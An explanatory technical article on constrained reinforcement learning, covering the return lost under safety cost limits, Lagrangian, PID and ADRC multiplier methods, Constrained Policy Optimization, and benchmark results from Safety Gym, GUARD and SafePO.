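# The price of safety: return lost by constrained reinforcement learning agents

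## What a safety limit costs an agent

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, takes actions in an environment, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings higher numbers. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a count of unsafe events and a limit on that count. Agents trained under such a limit usually do worse at their task than agents trained without one. Part of the gap may come from the task, since some tasks can't be done both quickly and safely. The rest comes from training that fails to find good safe behaviour even though it exists.

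In one task from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released in 2019, a small wheeled robot drives across a flat floor to a marked goal. Each time it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else, until time runs out. The floor also has circular hazard zones, which the robot can enter but should avoid. The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns its sensor readings into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. After every time step the environment issues a *reward*, which in this task includes a bonus for moving closer to the goal and another for reaching it. The policy's *return*, J_r(π), is the total reward in one run, or *episode*, averaged over many episodes, where π stands for the policy. *Cost* is a separate signal that is 1 for each time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, and its average total per episode is J_c(π).

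The reward contains no trace of the hazards. An agent that trains on reward alone will drive straight through them whenever that is the shortest way. To stop this, the designer picks a cost limit d and poses a different problem:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

This is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy that meets the limit is *feasible*. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the paper that introduced Safety Gym, proposed the CMDP as the standard way to state safety requirements for learning agents. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but the paper's experiments combine everything into one cost with d = 25. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so the robot may spend 2.5% of its time, on average, doing something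 unsafe.

What does the limit cost? There are two quantities here, and they are easy to confuse. Write J_r∗(d) for the highest return that any feasible policy achieves at limit d, and J_r∗(∞) for the highest return with no limit at all. Then

unavoidable loss = J_r∗(∞) − J_r∗(d).

Nobody running a benchmark observes either term. They train one agent without the limit and another with it, and subtract the second return from the first. That is the *measured loss*, and a little algebra connects the two:

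measured loss = unavoidable loss + shortfall of the constrained agent − shortfall of the unconstrained agent,

where an agent's shortfall is the distance between its return and the best return possible under its own rules. If constrained training goes badly, the measured loss overstates the price of safety. If unconstrained training goes badly, it understates it. It also understates the price when the "constrained" agent breaks its limit, because that agent is collecting return that no feasible policy may be able to reach.

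### Two routes to the goal

Suppose the robot can take one of two routes in each episode. The fast route cuts through the hazards and earns a return of 10 at a cost of 50. The slow route goes around them and earns 6 at a cost of 0. With no limit on cost, the best policy always takes the fast route.

With d = 25, always taking the fast route breaks the limit, but the robot can choose at random at the start of each episode, taking the fast route with probability p. Its return is 6 + 4p and its cost is 50p. The limit requires 50p ≤ 25, so p can be at most one half. The best return is therefore 8, an unavoidable loss of 2. For any limit up to 50, the same steps give p = d/50 and a best return of 6 + 0.08d, and above 50 the limit no longer affects the best return.

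| Cost limit d | Best return, free to randomise | Unavoidable loss | Best return, one fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 25 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 40 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 50 or more | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A limit on average cost permits the half-and-half policy, even though the robot spends 50 steps in the hazards, twice the limit, in every second episode. Ray and colleagues note that the CMDP framework can be extended to other kinds of constraint, such as a ceiling on the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some number. If the designer required a cost of 25 or less in every episode, only the slow route would be allowed, and the loss would be 4.

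The last column of the table shows a robot that may not randomise. It earns 6 at every limit below 50, so at d = 25 the ban on randomness doubles the loss. Szepesvári (2020) explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that an ordinary decision problem always has a best policy that never randomises, whereas the best policy in a CMDP may have to. With finitely many states and n limits, some best policy randomises in at most n states. He also grants that designers have reasons to dislike randomness. For example, if a car chose its lane at random and hit someone, that choice would be hard to explain to the person.

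The ban on randomising may matter less for robots than the table suggests. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, the best-return curve for non-randomising policies in continuous-space problems has no jumps of the kind in the last column. The intuition is that the environment can supply the randomness instead. Safety Gym reshuffles the floor layout before each episode, so a robot with a fixed rule can take the fast route on some layouts and the slow route on others, and still average 25.

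If the example also has a third route that earns 10 at a cost of 0, such as a clear lane along the wall, no safety limit reduces the best possible return. An agent trained without the limit still has no reason to prefer the new lane, because the route through the hazards earns the same return, so it may keep running up a cost of 50. A high cost in an unconstrained agent therefore does not show that safety requires giving up return in that environment. If constrained training never discovers the lane, a benchmark will still record a loss, all of it due to the training.

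### The curve of best return against the limit

Some of this holds beyond the toy case. Tightening the limit can never raise the best return, because every policy that satisfies d = 10 also satisfies d = 25. The unavoidable loss is zero if at least one of the policies that are best without the limit also satisfies it. Otherwise, every feasible policy earns less than the unconstrained best.

The curve is also concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. Take the best policy for one limit and the best policy for another, and toss a fair coin between them before each episode. The mixture's return is the average of the two returns, and its cost is at most the average of the two limits. So the best return at the halfway limit is at least that average, and the same goes for any other weighting of the coin. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero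 Duality Gap*, proved this for problems with continuous states and actions. They also showed that the coin is dispensable: a single policy exists that visits each combination of state and action as often as the mixture does. (Their version counts later rewards for less than earlier ones, but the coin argument works for plain sums too.)

Concavity means that each further cut of the same size in the limit lowers the best return by at least as much as the one before. The losses don't grow in the two-route example because its curve is a straight line up to 50. They do grow if the clear lane is replaced with a middling route that earns 9 at a cost of 20. Tightening the limit from 50 to 20 then lowers the best return by 1, and tightening it from 20 to 0 lowers it by another 3.

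Concavity also helps in interpreting benchmark scores, because a straight line between any two achievable points never rises above the curve. Suppose a robot can park in a safe spot for a return of 0 at no cost, or act without restraint for a return of 10 at a cost of 50. Then some policy achieves a return of at least 5 at a limit of d = 25, regardless of the floor's layout. If the trained agent's return is 2 at that limit, training accounts for at least 3 of the 8 points by which it falls short of the unrestrained return.

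### Why a limit and not a penalty

The older way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a fixed penalty from the agent's reward for each unsafe step. The designer picks a weight w, and the agent maximises J_r(π) − w·J_c(π). This is simpler than enforcing a safety limit, and any standard training algorithm can handle it.

Ray and colleagues had two objections to using a fixed penalty weight. The first is that nobody can work out in advance which weight will produce the level of safety they want. Too small a penalty gives an unsafe agent, and too large a penalty may give one that learns nothing. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, similarly warn that with a large weight on safety, a policy can be safe simply because it never reaches the goal. The second objection is that a fixed weight, even one that eventually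 leads to a safe policy, does not account for what the agent does while it is still learning.

OpenAI's announcement *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the first complaint with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. The alternative is to set an acceptable collision rate and have the training procedure raise the fine until the car meets it.

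For the two-route robot, no penalty weight singles out the half-and-half policy. With a penalty weight of w, the fast route is worth 10 − 50w and the slow route is worth 6. If w is below 0.08, the robot always takes the fast route and breaks the limit. If w is above 0.08, it always takes the slow route and earns 2 points less return than the limit allows. At exactly 0.08, the two routes tie, and so does every mixture of them. This weight is also the slope of the best-return curve and the value that the Lagrange multiplier in the next section must reach.

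This is compatible with a result of Paternain and colleagues, though the two may seem to conflict. They showed that varying the weight traces out the same frontier of return against cost as varying the limit. At the correct weight, the best constrained policy is optimal, but other policies tie with it, and some of those violate the limit. Szepesvári calls the hope of solving a CMDP with one well-chosen weight the "scalarization fallacy".

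Evidence from outside reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none landed on the 70% target. The closest one that met the requirement reached 74% accuracy. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit the target for 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried, with 84% accuracy. This is one small task, and they concede that a finer search might well have found a workable weight. Still, ten points of accuracy is a lot to lose to a badly set penalty, and a reader who saw only the 74% could easily attribute the low accuracy to the requirement itself. They also argue that stated limits help accountability,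 because loosening one is a visible decision, while lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning.

A penalty remains the better tool when less of something is always somewhat better, with no natural threshold. But Ray and colleagues think a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the limit d marks that point.

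Their second complaint is a weaker argument for limits. They write that the constrained formulation resolves it only if the agent also satisfies the limit throughout training. The CMDP defines which final policies are acceptable, but by their own account it does not describe how to satisfy the limit during training, so safety during that period depends on the algorithm.

### When the cost function is wrong

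A more basic objection is that constrained reinforcement learning just moves the problem of misspecification from the reward function to the cost function. Researchers in AI safety worry that a designer will write a reward function that looks right, and the agent will find a way to score well on it while doing something nobody wanted. The designer also has to write the cost function, and if it omits some kind of harm, the agent will stay under its limit and still be unsafe.

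Ray and colleagues take the objection seriously. They reply that limits combine well with the main proposed remedy, learning what people want from human data instead of writing it by hand, because the techniques that learn a reward function this way can also learn a cost function. They conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s makes the learning easier. A reward for assembling one kind of widget helps little with assembling another, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building.

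The transfer argument is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it. When OpenAI released Safety Gym, it listed combining constrained training with human preferences as an open problem. In their reply, they also do not deny the core of the objection, that an agent with a faulty cost function can be unsafe while obeying its limit. The reply supports a more modest claim, that a limit is no harder to specify than a penalty, because both require a description of the same hazards.

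Errors in the cost function also distort the measured loss of return. If the designer draws the hazard circles twice as wide as the real danger, the robot gives up return to avoid harmless floor, and the unavoidable loss comes out too high. If the cost function leaves out real damage, the loss comes out too low. In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, the floor also holds a vase, and by design, hitting it adds nothing to the cost, so a robot that knocks it over in every episode can still have a cost of zero.

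## How Lagrangian methods and CPO enforce the limit

Once a designer has chosen a cost function and a limit, a training algorithm has to find a high-return policy that keeps cost within the limit. Lagrangian methods penalize cost and adjust the penalty until cost settles at the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) applies the limit to each policy update. Both methods lose more return than the limit requires, and both sometimes exceed the limit.

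### A penalty that adjusts itself

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the neural network that produces the policy. A Lagrangian method combines return and cost in one expression,

L(θ, λ) = J_r(θ) − λ(J_c(θ) − d),

and solves max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0. The number λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. If a policy's cost is above d, a large enough λ makes L arbitrarily low, so that policy cannot be the maximum. If its cost is below d, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The max–min problem is therefore the constrained problem in another form.

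In practice the algorithm alternates. It improves the policy a little at the current λ, measures the average cost of recent episodes, and then sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while it does not. Ray and colleagues attached this rule to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), two standard algorithms that keep each update of the policy small. The results are PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian.

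PPO learns from *advantages*. The reward advantage A_r of an action is the extra return that the agent can expect from it, compared with the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. A_c is the same comparison for cost. PPO-Lagrangian makes an action more likely when the blend

(A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ)

is positive, and less likely when it is negative. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the division by 1 + λ: without it, a large λ causes large changes in the network and destabilises learning. The division also shrinks the reward's share of the signal. At λ = 10, reward carries one eleventh of the weight.

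For typical settings, SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for an open library of these algorithms, starts λ at 0.001 with η = 0.035 and d = 25, and uses an episode cost of 50 as its example. One plain gradient step gives

λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876,

which lifts the weight on cost from 0.1% to 47% in a single update. SafePO's real step is much smaller, because the library updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Adam's first step is about η itself, so λ would reach roughly 0.036.

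### The multiplier as a price

While λ stays fixed, improving the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Let D(λ) be the highest L that any policy reaches at a given λ. D(λ) is never below the best feasible return, because the best feasible policy has J_c ≤ d, so the penalty term cannot push its L below its return. The minimum of D is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible return, and the difference between the two is the *duality gap*. If the gap were positive, a Lagrangian method could fall short of the best feasible policy even with perfect training.

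Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero if the reward and cost per step are bounded and at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit, a requirement known as Slater's condition. A limit of zero violates Slater's condition because cost cannot be negative. The proof relies on the concavity of the best-return curve. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) later reused the theorem for problems that weigh bad outcomes more heavily than a plain average does.

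The two-route robot illustrates the theorem. With d = 25, the fast route is best when λ is below 0.08, so D(λ) is 10 − 25λ. Above 0.08, the other route is best and D(λ) is 6 + 25λ. D is lowest at λ = 0.08, where it equals 8, the best feasible return.

A zero gap also fixes the meaning of λ. Let λ∗ be the value at which D is lowest, so that D(λ∗) = J_r∗(d). By the definition of D, every policy π satisfies J_r(π) − λ∗(J_c(π) − d) ≤ J_r∗(d). Apply this to the best policy for some other limit d′, whose cost is at most d′, and the result is

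J_r∗(d′) ≤ J_r∗(d) + λ∗(d′ − d).

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ∗ that touches the best-return curve at d and lies on or above it everywhere else, so λ∗ is the slope of the curve at d. This slope is the marginal price of safety, the return that one more permitted unsafe step would add.

The multiplier λ∗ depends on the reward scale. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same but λ∗ grows tenfold, and step sizes that worked before no longer do. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. With this correction, their learning curves on a simple navigation task stayed nearly identical as they varied the reward scale by a factor of 100.

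The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. For a network that can imitate any policy to within an error ε, Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting gap is at most a multiple of ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later steps count for less. They concede that most networks in use are not this flexible, because they output only an average action and sometimes a spread. Their convergence result also assumes that ordinary training comes within some error δ of the best policy at every λ, and δ carries over into the final error. The theorem therefore rules out the Lagrangian form itself as a source of lost return but leaves poor training as a possible cause.

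They tested this in a small grid world where the shortest path crosses an unsafe bridge. When they computed the best policy exactly for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero. With a very coarse representation, the agent learned no successful policy.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

A correct λ∗ exists, but the agent's behaviour can be extremely sensitive to it. As with a fixed penalty, if the multiplier is slightly off 0.08, the two-route robot takes one route every time.

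Suppose the policy adapts fully before each change in λ, and the plain update uses η = 0.035. At λ = 0.001 the robot takes the fast route at a cost of 50, and λ rises to 0.876. The robot then switches to the slow route, its cost drops to 0, and λ falls back to 0.001. This cycle repeats forever. The return averages 8 and the cost averages 25 over the updates, which is the best possible result, but training never produces the half-and-half policy. A smaller η narrows the swings in λ but does not stop the switching.

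Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues proved a general version of this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). If λ keeps updating while the agent acts, the agent's long-run behaviour meets the limits and comes close to the best return. But the policy at any single update isn't guaranteed to be good. They propose giving λ to the policy as an extra input and updating it even after training ends. Standard benchmark agents don't do this, so a score taken at the end of training may come from a policy that is above or below the limit.

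Real policies change gradually, so the agent oscillates smoothly between routes instead of switching abruptly. Let p be the probability of the fast route. Gradient training raises p while λ is below 0.08 and lowers it while λ is above. λ rises while p is above one half and falls while p is below. Starting from p = 1, λ climbs past 0.08 and p begins to fall, but λ keeps climbing because the cost is still over the limit. λ peaks when the cost reaches the limit of 25. It is then well above 0.08, so p keeps falling and the cost drops further than the limit requires. In this idealised case, p swings between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

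Stooke and colleagues use control engineering to explain the oscillations. The update adds up past violations, which makes it an *integral controller*, and λ trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Curvature in the return or the cost can damp the oscillations, but the two-route example has none because both are linear in p. In their experiments, the plain update oscillated or overshot in most Safety Gym environments.

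The right penalty weight λ can also change during training. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, with a limit meant to keep it inside a narrower zone. Their Lagrangian baseline roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. Unsafe running suddenly earned high reward, λ could not rise fast enough, and the cost spiked. On the same task, a fixed penalty of 1 led to massive costs, and a penalty of 5 produced agents that never learned to earn any reward.

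Starting with a high λ avoids the early violations but can reduce return. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000 on two simpler tasks, the agents met the limit, but their return could be substantially lower. *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to another software library, OmniSafe, similarly warns that a high starting value or step size may lower the reward, while low ones may lead to violations.

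Some tasks are less sensitive to the exact value of λ. If the task includes the middling route from the earlier example, which earns 9 at a cost of 20, that route is best for any λ between about 0.033 and 0.15. A limit of 20 then falls on a corner of the best-return curve, so a rough λ is good enough. A limit of 25 falls on a straight stretch, where a small change in λ can again switch which route is best.

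### PID and ADRC multipliers

Stooke and colleagues replaced the integral rule with PID control, a standard method for regulating machines, which computes λ from three terms:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_c − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_c − J_c,prev)).

I is the running sum of past violations, kept at or above zero, and J_c,prev is the cost at the previous update. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term, and setting K_P = K_D = 0 gives the plain update. If the cost falls from 50 to 30 with d = 25, the sum I still grows by 5, but the proportional term shrinks from 25K_P to 5K_P, so with a large enough K_P the penalty falls before the cost reaches the limit. The K_D term acts only when cost is rising, so it can raise λ before a violation occurs.

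Raising K_I, the step size of the plain update, also removes the waves, but it lowers the return. In one test with a four-legged robot, a high K_I made λ swing between extremes from one update to the next, and the final return dropped. Adding the proportional term at a moderate K_I kept λ fairly steady and the return high. On another task with the same robot, adding the proportional term produced combinations of high return and low total violation that the plain update did not reach at any setting.

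PID control still depends on its constants. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found that its average cost was 27 on one navigation task with a limit of 10, while the plain update ended at 9. They had set K_P to 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues mostly used 0.25 or 1, so the result may reflect the settings more than the method.

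Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, adapt λ with Active Disturbance Rejection Control (ADRC). Their rule includes PID control as a special case and adds two features. First, it steers the cost towards a moving target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d, so λ doesn't have to close a large gap at once. Second, it continuously estimates and offsets everything other than λ that moves the cost, such as noise and the agent's own learning.

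They report reductions of up to 74% in how often agents violate the limit during training, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost, but the gains vary widely. On a task where a simulated race car drives to goals, PPO violated the limit 81% of the time with the plain update, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC. With DDPG, a different learning algorithm, the rates were 71%, 72% and 68%.

Lowering an agent's cost is an improvement only while the agent is above its limit, because below the limit it leaves permitted cost unused. On a simulated swimmer trained with PPO, switching the multiplier's controller from PID to ADRC cut the average cost of the final policies from 22.4 to 16.8 and their return from 30.1 to 29.4. Under TRPO, the same switch lowered cost slightly and raised return from 28.7 to 36.3, so a steadier multiplier can recover return as well as improve safety.

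### One CPO update

CPO does not wait for a penalty to find its level. It adds the cost limit to TRPO's update and works out a fresh price each time. Let x be the proposed change in θ. The algorithm solves

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g and b are gradients, which give the rate at which return and cost change with each number in θ, and c = J_c − d is the current excess cost. H measures how strongly changes in θ alter the policy's choice of actions. The last condition defines the *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the straight-line forecasts to be usable. One update goes as follows:

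1. Run the current policy and estimate g, b, c and H from the episodes.
2. Check whether any step in the trust region can meet the cost condition. The largest cost reduction available is √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b), so a solution exists if c is no larger than that.
3. If one exists, move in the direction H⁻¹(g − νb), where ν is the price of cost for this step alone.
4. If none exists, take a recovery step in the direction −H⁻¹b, which lowers cost as fast as possible and ignores reward.
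5. Shorten the step until the estimates from step 1 show that it meets the conditions.

A hypothetical policy with two adjustable numbers illustrates the trade-off between return and cost. The first number controls speed, and each unit increase adds 3 points of return and 10 of cost. The second controls steering, and each unit increase adds 4 points of return and no cost. The trust region allows a step of total length 1, and the cost limit is 25.

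| Current cost | Change in speed, steering | ν | Forecast change in return | Forecast cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | +0.6, +0.8 | 0 | +5 | 21 |
| 25 | 0, +1 | 0.3 | +4 | 25 |
| 31 | −0.6, +0.8 | 0.6 | +1.4 | 25 |
| 40 | −1, 0 | recovery | −3 | 30 |

When the agent's cost is well below the limit of 25, the constraint doesn't change the update. At the limit, the agent stops gaining speed and uses the whole step to improve its steering. At a cost of 40, no permitted step can bring the cost down to 25, so the agent loses 3 points of return to move closer to the limit.

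### Where the approximations fail

Achiam and colleagues first derived an update that keeps every policy within the limit, by adding a safety margin that grows with the distance between the old and new policies. When γ is close to 1, the margin is so steep that the steps may be tiny. They therefore replaced it with the trust region, which permits larger steps but weakens the guarantee to

J_c(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_c/(1 − γ)².

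In this bound, ε_c is the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in the state where that average is largest. With the typical values γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400 × ε_c. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound adds no further limit once ε_c passes about 0.07.

The bound also assumes the exact cost condition, whereas CPO uses the straight-line version. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which presents a later method built on CPO, explains that the quantities CPO optimises match the true ones in value and slope at the current policy but can diverge away from it. The forecasts are also noisy because each update uses limited data. In Safety Gym, each update for the two simpler robots used 30,000 time steps, or 30 episodes. Step 5 cannot catch a bad estimate, because it reuses the same episodes.

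For these reasons, Achiam and colleagues trained a model to predict the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, and added that probability to the cost as a safety factor. This made up for almost all of the approximation error in their experiments, where CPO held closer to the limit than the Lagrangian baseline without losing return. Ray and colleagues left the predictor out, and CPO's costs stayed above the limit on virtually all Safety Gym tasks, while the Lagrangian methods roughly met it.

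This may be because the two approaches differ in memory. Suppose every CPO step adds 6 more units of cost than forecast. An agent at 25 plans to stay there and lands at 31. It then plans a cut of 6, but the same error cancels the cut and it remains at 31. A Lagrangian method would here raise λ at every update until the measured cost came down. Stooke and colleagues similarly point out that in PID control, the integral term removes a steady violation.

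Several later algorithms change how CPO computes its step. Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) takes a step for reward alone, then moves to the nearest policy whose forecast cost meets the limit. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) finds the ideal next policy without regard to the network, then fits the network to it with ordinary gradient steps, which avoids H. Like PCPO, Constrained Update Projection (CUP) improves reward before projecting, but it uses gradient steps in place of CPO's straight-line forecasts.

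### Where return goes and where cost gets through

| Stage | Lagrangian methods | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the price of cost | λ carries over from earlier updates. A low start lets cost through, and a past violation can leave λ too high, which loses return. | ν starts afresh, so past violations cause no lasting caution, but repeated forecast errors go uncorrected. |
| Changing the policy | No check on the new policy's cost, so cost gets through whenever λ lags. | A forecast caps the cost, so cost gets through when the forecast is too low. |
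| Cost far above the limit | Reward keeps some weight, and the violation can last for many updates. | Recovery steps ignore reward, so return can fall until the cost is back within reach. |
| Cost below the limit | λ needs time to fall, and the agent loses return while it waits. | ν drops to zero as soon as the limit stops binding, so little return is lost. |
| End of training | Cost may sit on either side of the limit. | Cost can settle above the limit. |

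The multiplier λ∗ converts these errors in cost into bounds on return. By the straight-line inequality above, a policy whose cost is e above the limit earns at most λ∗e more than the best feasible policy, and one whose cost is e below the limit earns at least λ∗e less. For the two-route robot, whose best feasible return is 8, a final cost of 31 can add at most 0.48 to that return, while a final cost of 15 loses at least 0.8. An agent whose cost swings evenly around the limit therefore averages no more than the best feasible return, and it averages less where the best-return curve bends.

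## What the benchmarks measured

Safety Gym gave researchers a common set of tasks for comparing constrained agents with unconstrained ones. In its 2019 results, agents that roughly met the safety limit lost most of their return. In later benchmarks, losses ranged from almost none to almost all of the return, depending on the task, the software and the unconstrained agent used for comparison.

### Safety Gym

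Safety Gym combines three robots with three tasks. Point slides across a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two driven wheels that it must coordinate to turn or drive. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must first learn to walk. In Goal, described earlier, the robot moves to successive goals. In Button it presses whichever button lights up, and in Push it moves a box to a goal.

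Each of the nine combinations comes at three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some, and level 2 is dense with them. Depending on the task, the unsafe elements are hazard circles, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The 18 combinations at levels 1 and 2 form the benchmark for constrained agents.

Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 and used three random seeds per task. They trained Point and Car agents for 10 million time steps, or 10,000 episodes, and Doggo agents for 100 million time steps. They tuned the algorithms by hand and warned readers not to take the results as the best each algorithm can do.

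Because returns differ in scale between tasks, they divided each agent's final return by that of unconstrained PPO on the same task. For safety, they took the agent's excess cost over the limit, counting it as zero for an agent below the limit, and divided it by PPO's excess. A violation of 1 therefore means that the agent overshoots the limit by as much as PPO does. They also compared the cost per step over the whole of training. The averages over the 18 tasks were:

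| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Cost during training, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

By this measure, PPO-Lagrangian gave up 76% of PPO's return and TRPO-Lagrangian 67%. The loss varied widely with the level and the robot:

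| Tasks | Return, PPO-Lagrangian | Return, TRPO-Lagrangian | Return, CPO | Violation, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.354 | 0.509 | 0.946 | 0.757 |
| Level 2 | 0.126 | 0.153 | 0.621 | 0.428 |
| Point | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.005 | 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.794 | 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.054 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

TRPO-Lagrangian lost about half of PPO's return at level 1 and 85% at level 2. Both Lagrangian methods lost nearly all of the return with Doggo, which lowers their overall averages. Without Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian would average 0.36 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.47.

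The unconstrained algorithms taught Doggo to walk, and the Lagrangian methods found safe policies with useful returns for Point. Ray and colleagues concluded that constrained algorithms struggle to learn walking and safety together. A Doggo that never learns to walk incurs little safety cost and earns no return, which fits PPO-Lagrangian's score of 0.0.

### Why CPO's higher return was not cheaper safety

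CPO did not meet the limit, though it appears to lose only 22% of the return. Its average excess cost was 59% of PPO's, and with Doggo it was higher than PPO's. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, so CPO's extra return cannot place it above any agent that met the limit.

Even without that rule, CPO's extra return is unimpressive. Suppose each episode is run by an unconstrained TRPO agent with probability 0.516 and by a TRPO-Lagrangian agent otherwise. This mixture has a normalised return of 0.725 and a violation of at most 0.593, which is CPO's level. Choosing at random between the two agents therefore achieves about seven eighths of CPO's gain in return over TRPO-Lagrangian.

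The result contradicted the 2017 comparison by Achiam and colleagues, in which CPO beat its Lagrangian baseline on five tasks with other simulated robots. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers. The missing predictor of unsafe states explains at most part of the difference, because CPO nearly met the limit without it in the 2017 tests. Ray and colleagues infer that their tasks are harder.

The 2017 comparison also measured cost differently. On four of the five tasks, the learning curves show the cost plus the predictor's output, because both algorithms had to limit that sum. The sum is larger than the true cost, so an agent that holds it at the limit has a true cost somewhat below the limit.

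*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, found a similar contrast. It built every algorithm on TRPO, set the target cost to zero and tested eight robots, including a drone and two robot arms. Lagrangian methods were the safest group but lost a lot of return on complex robots. CPO and its variant PCPO kept their returns close to TRPO's but were less safe on those robots. Neither group could reliably reach zero cost.

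However, they found no consistent relation between a robot's complexity and its losses. Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward with the robot arms, one of which has only three joints. Doggo's failure may therefore depend less on its number of joints than the Safety Gym results suggest.

### Safety-Gymnasium, SafePO and OmniSafe

OpenAI did not maintain the algorithms it had released with Safety Gym, and the physics interface the environments used lost support after 2021. A group at Peking University built replacements. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the environments and added new robots and tasks. It also introduced SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, each in a single file. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presented a larger framework, which also covers agents that learn from recorded data or from a model of their environment.

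The new tasks include six in which a simulated body, such as a humanoid or a swimmer, earns more reward for moving faster but incurs cost for moving too fast. Averaged over these velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut PPO's cost by 98% and its return by 45%. Some loss is likely with any algorithm, because speed drives both reward and cost. But PPO-Lagrangian did not always use the cost it was allowed. The humanoid lost 28% of its return at a cost of 19, while the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, lost 57% at a cost of zero.

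Results varied much more in navigation. The table gives SafePO's average return on five Goal tasks, with the cost in brackets. The number in each task's name is its level, and the cost limit is again 25.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.3 (48) | 12.5 (38) | 19.0 (23) | 20.5 (27) |
| CarGoal1 | 32.6 (59) | 14.6 (10) | 27.5 (27) | 26.2 (41) |
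| CarGoal2 | 31.6 (216) | 0.6 (17) | 3.3 (47) | 3.6 (33) |
| DoggoGoal1 | 43.1 (57) | 2.0 (0) | 7.9 (17) | 12.7 (12) |
| DoggoGoal2 | 42.0 (123) | 0.1 (0) | 0.0 (0) | 0.0 (0) |

From CarGoal1 to CarGoal2, PPO's cost nearly quadruples while its return falls by only 1, because its reward does not depend on the hazards. TRPO-Lagrangian's return drops from 27.5 to 3.3, and its cost still ends at almost twice the limit. On DoggoGoal2, all three constrained agents get almost no return and incur no cost, although the limit is 25.

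CPO looks better here than it did in 2019. It met the cost limit on all six velocity tasks, and on PointGoal1 it kept 78% of PPO's return while only slightly exceeding the limit. On DoggoGoal1 it earned the highest return of SafePO's eight constrained algorithms at a cost of 12, so a legged robot can learn to stay within the limit and still earn some return.

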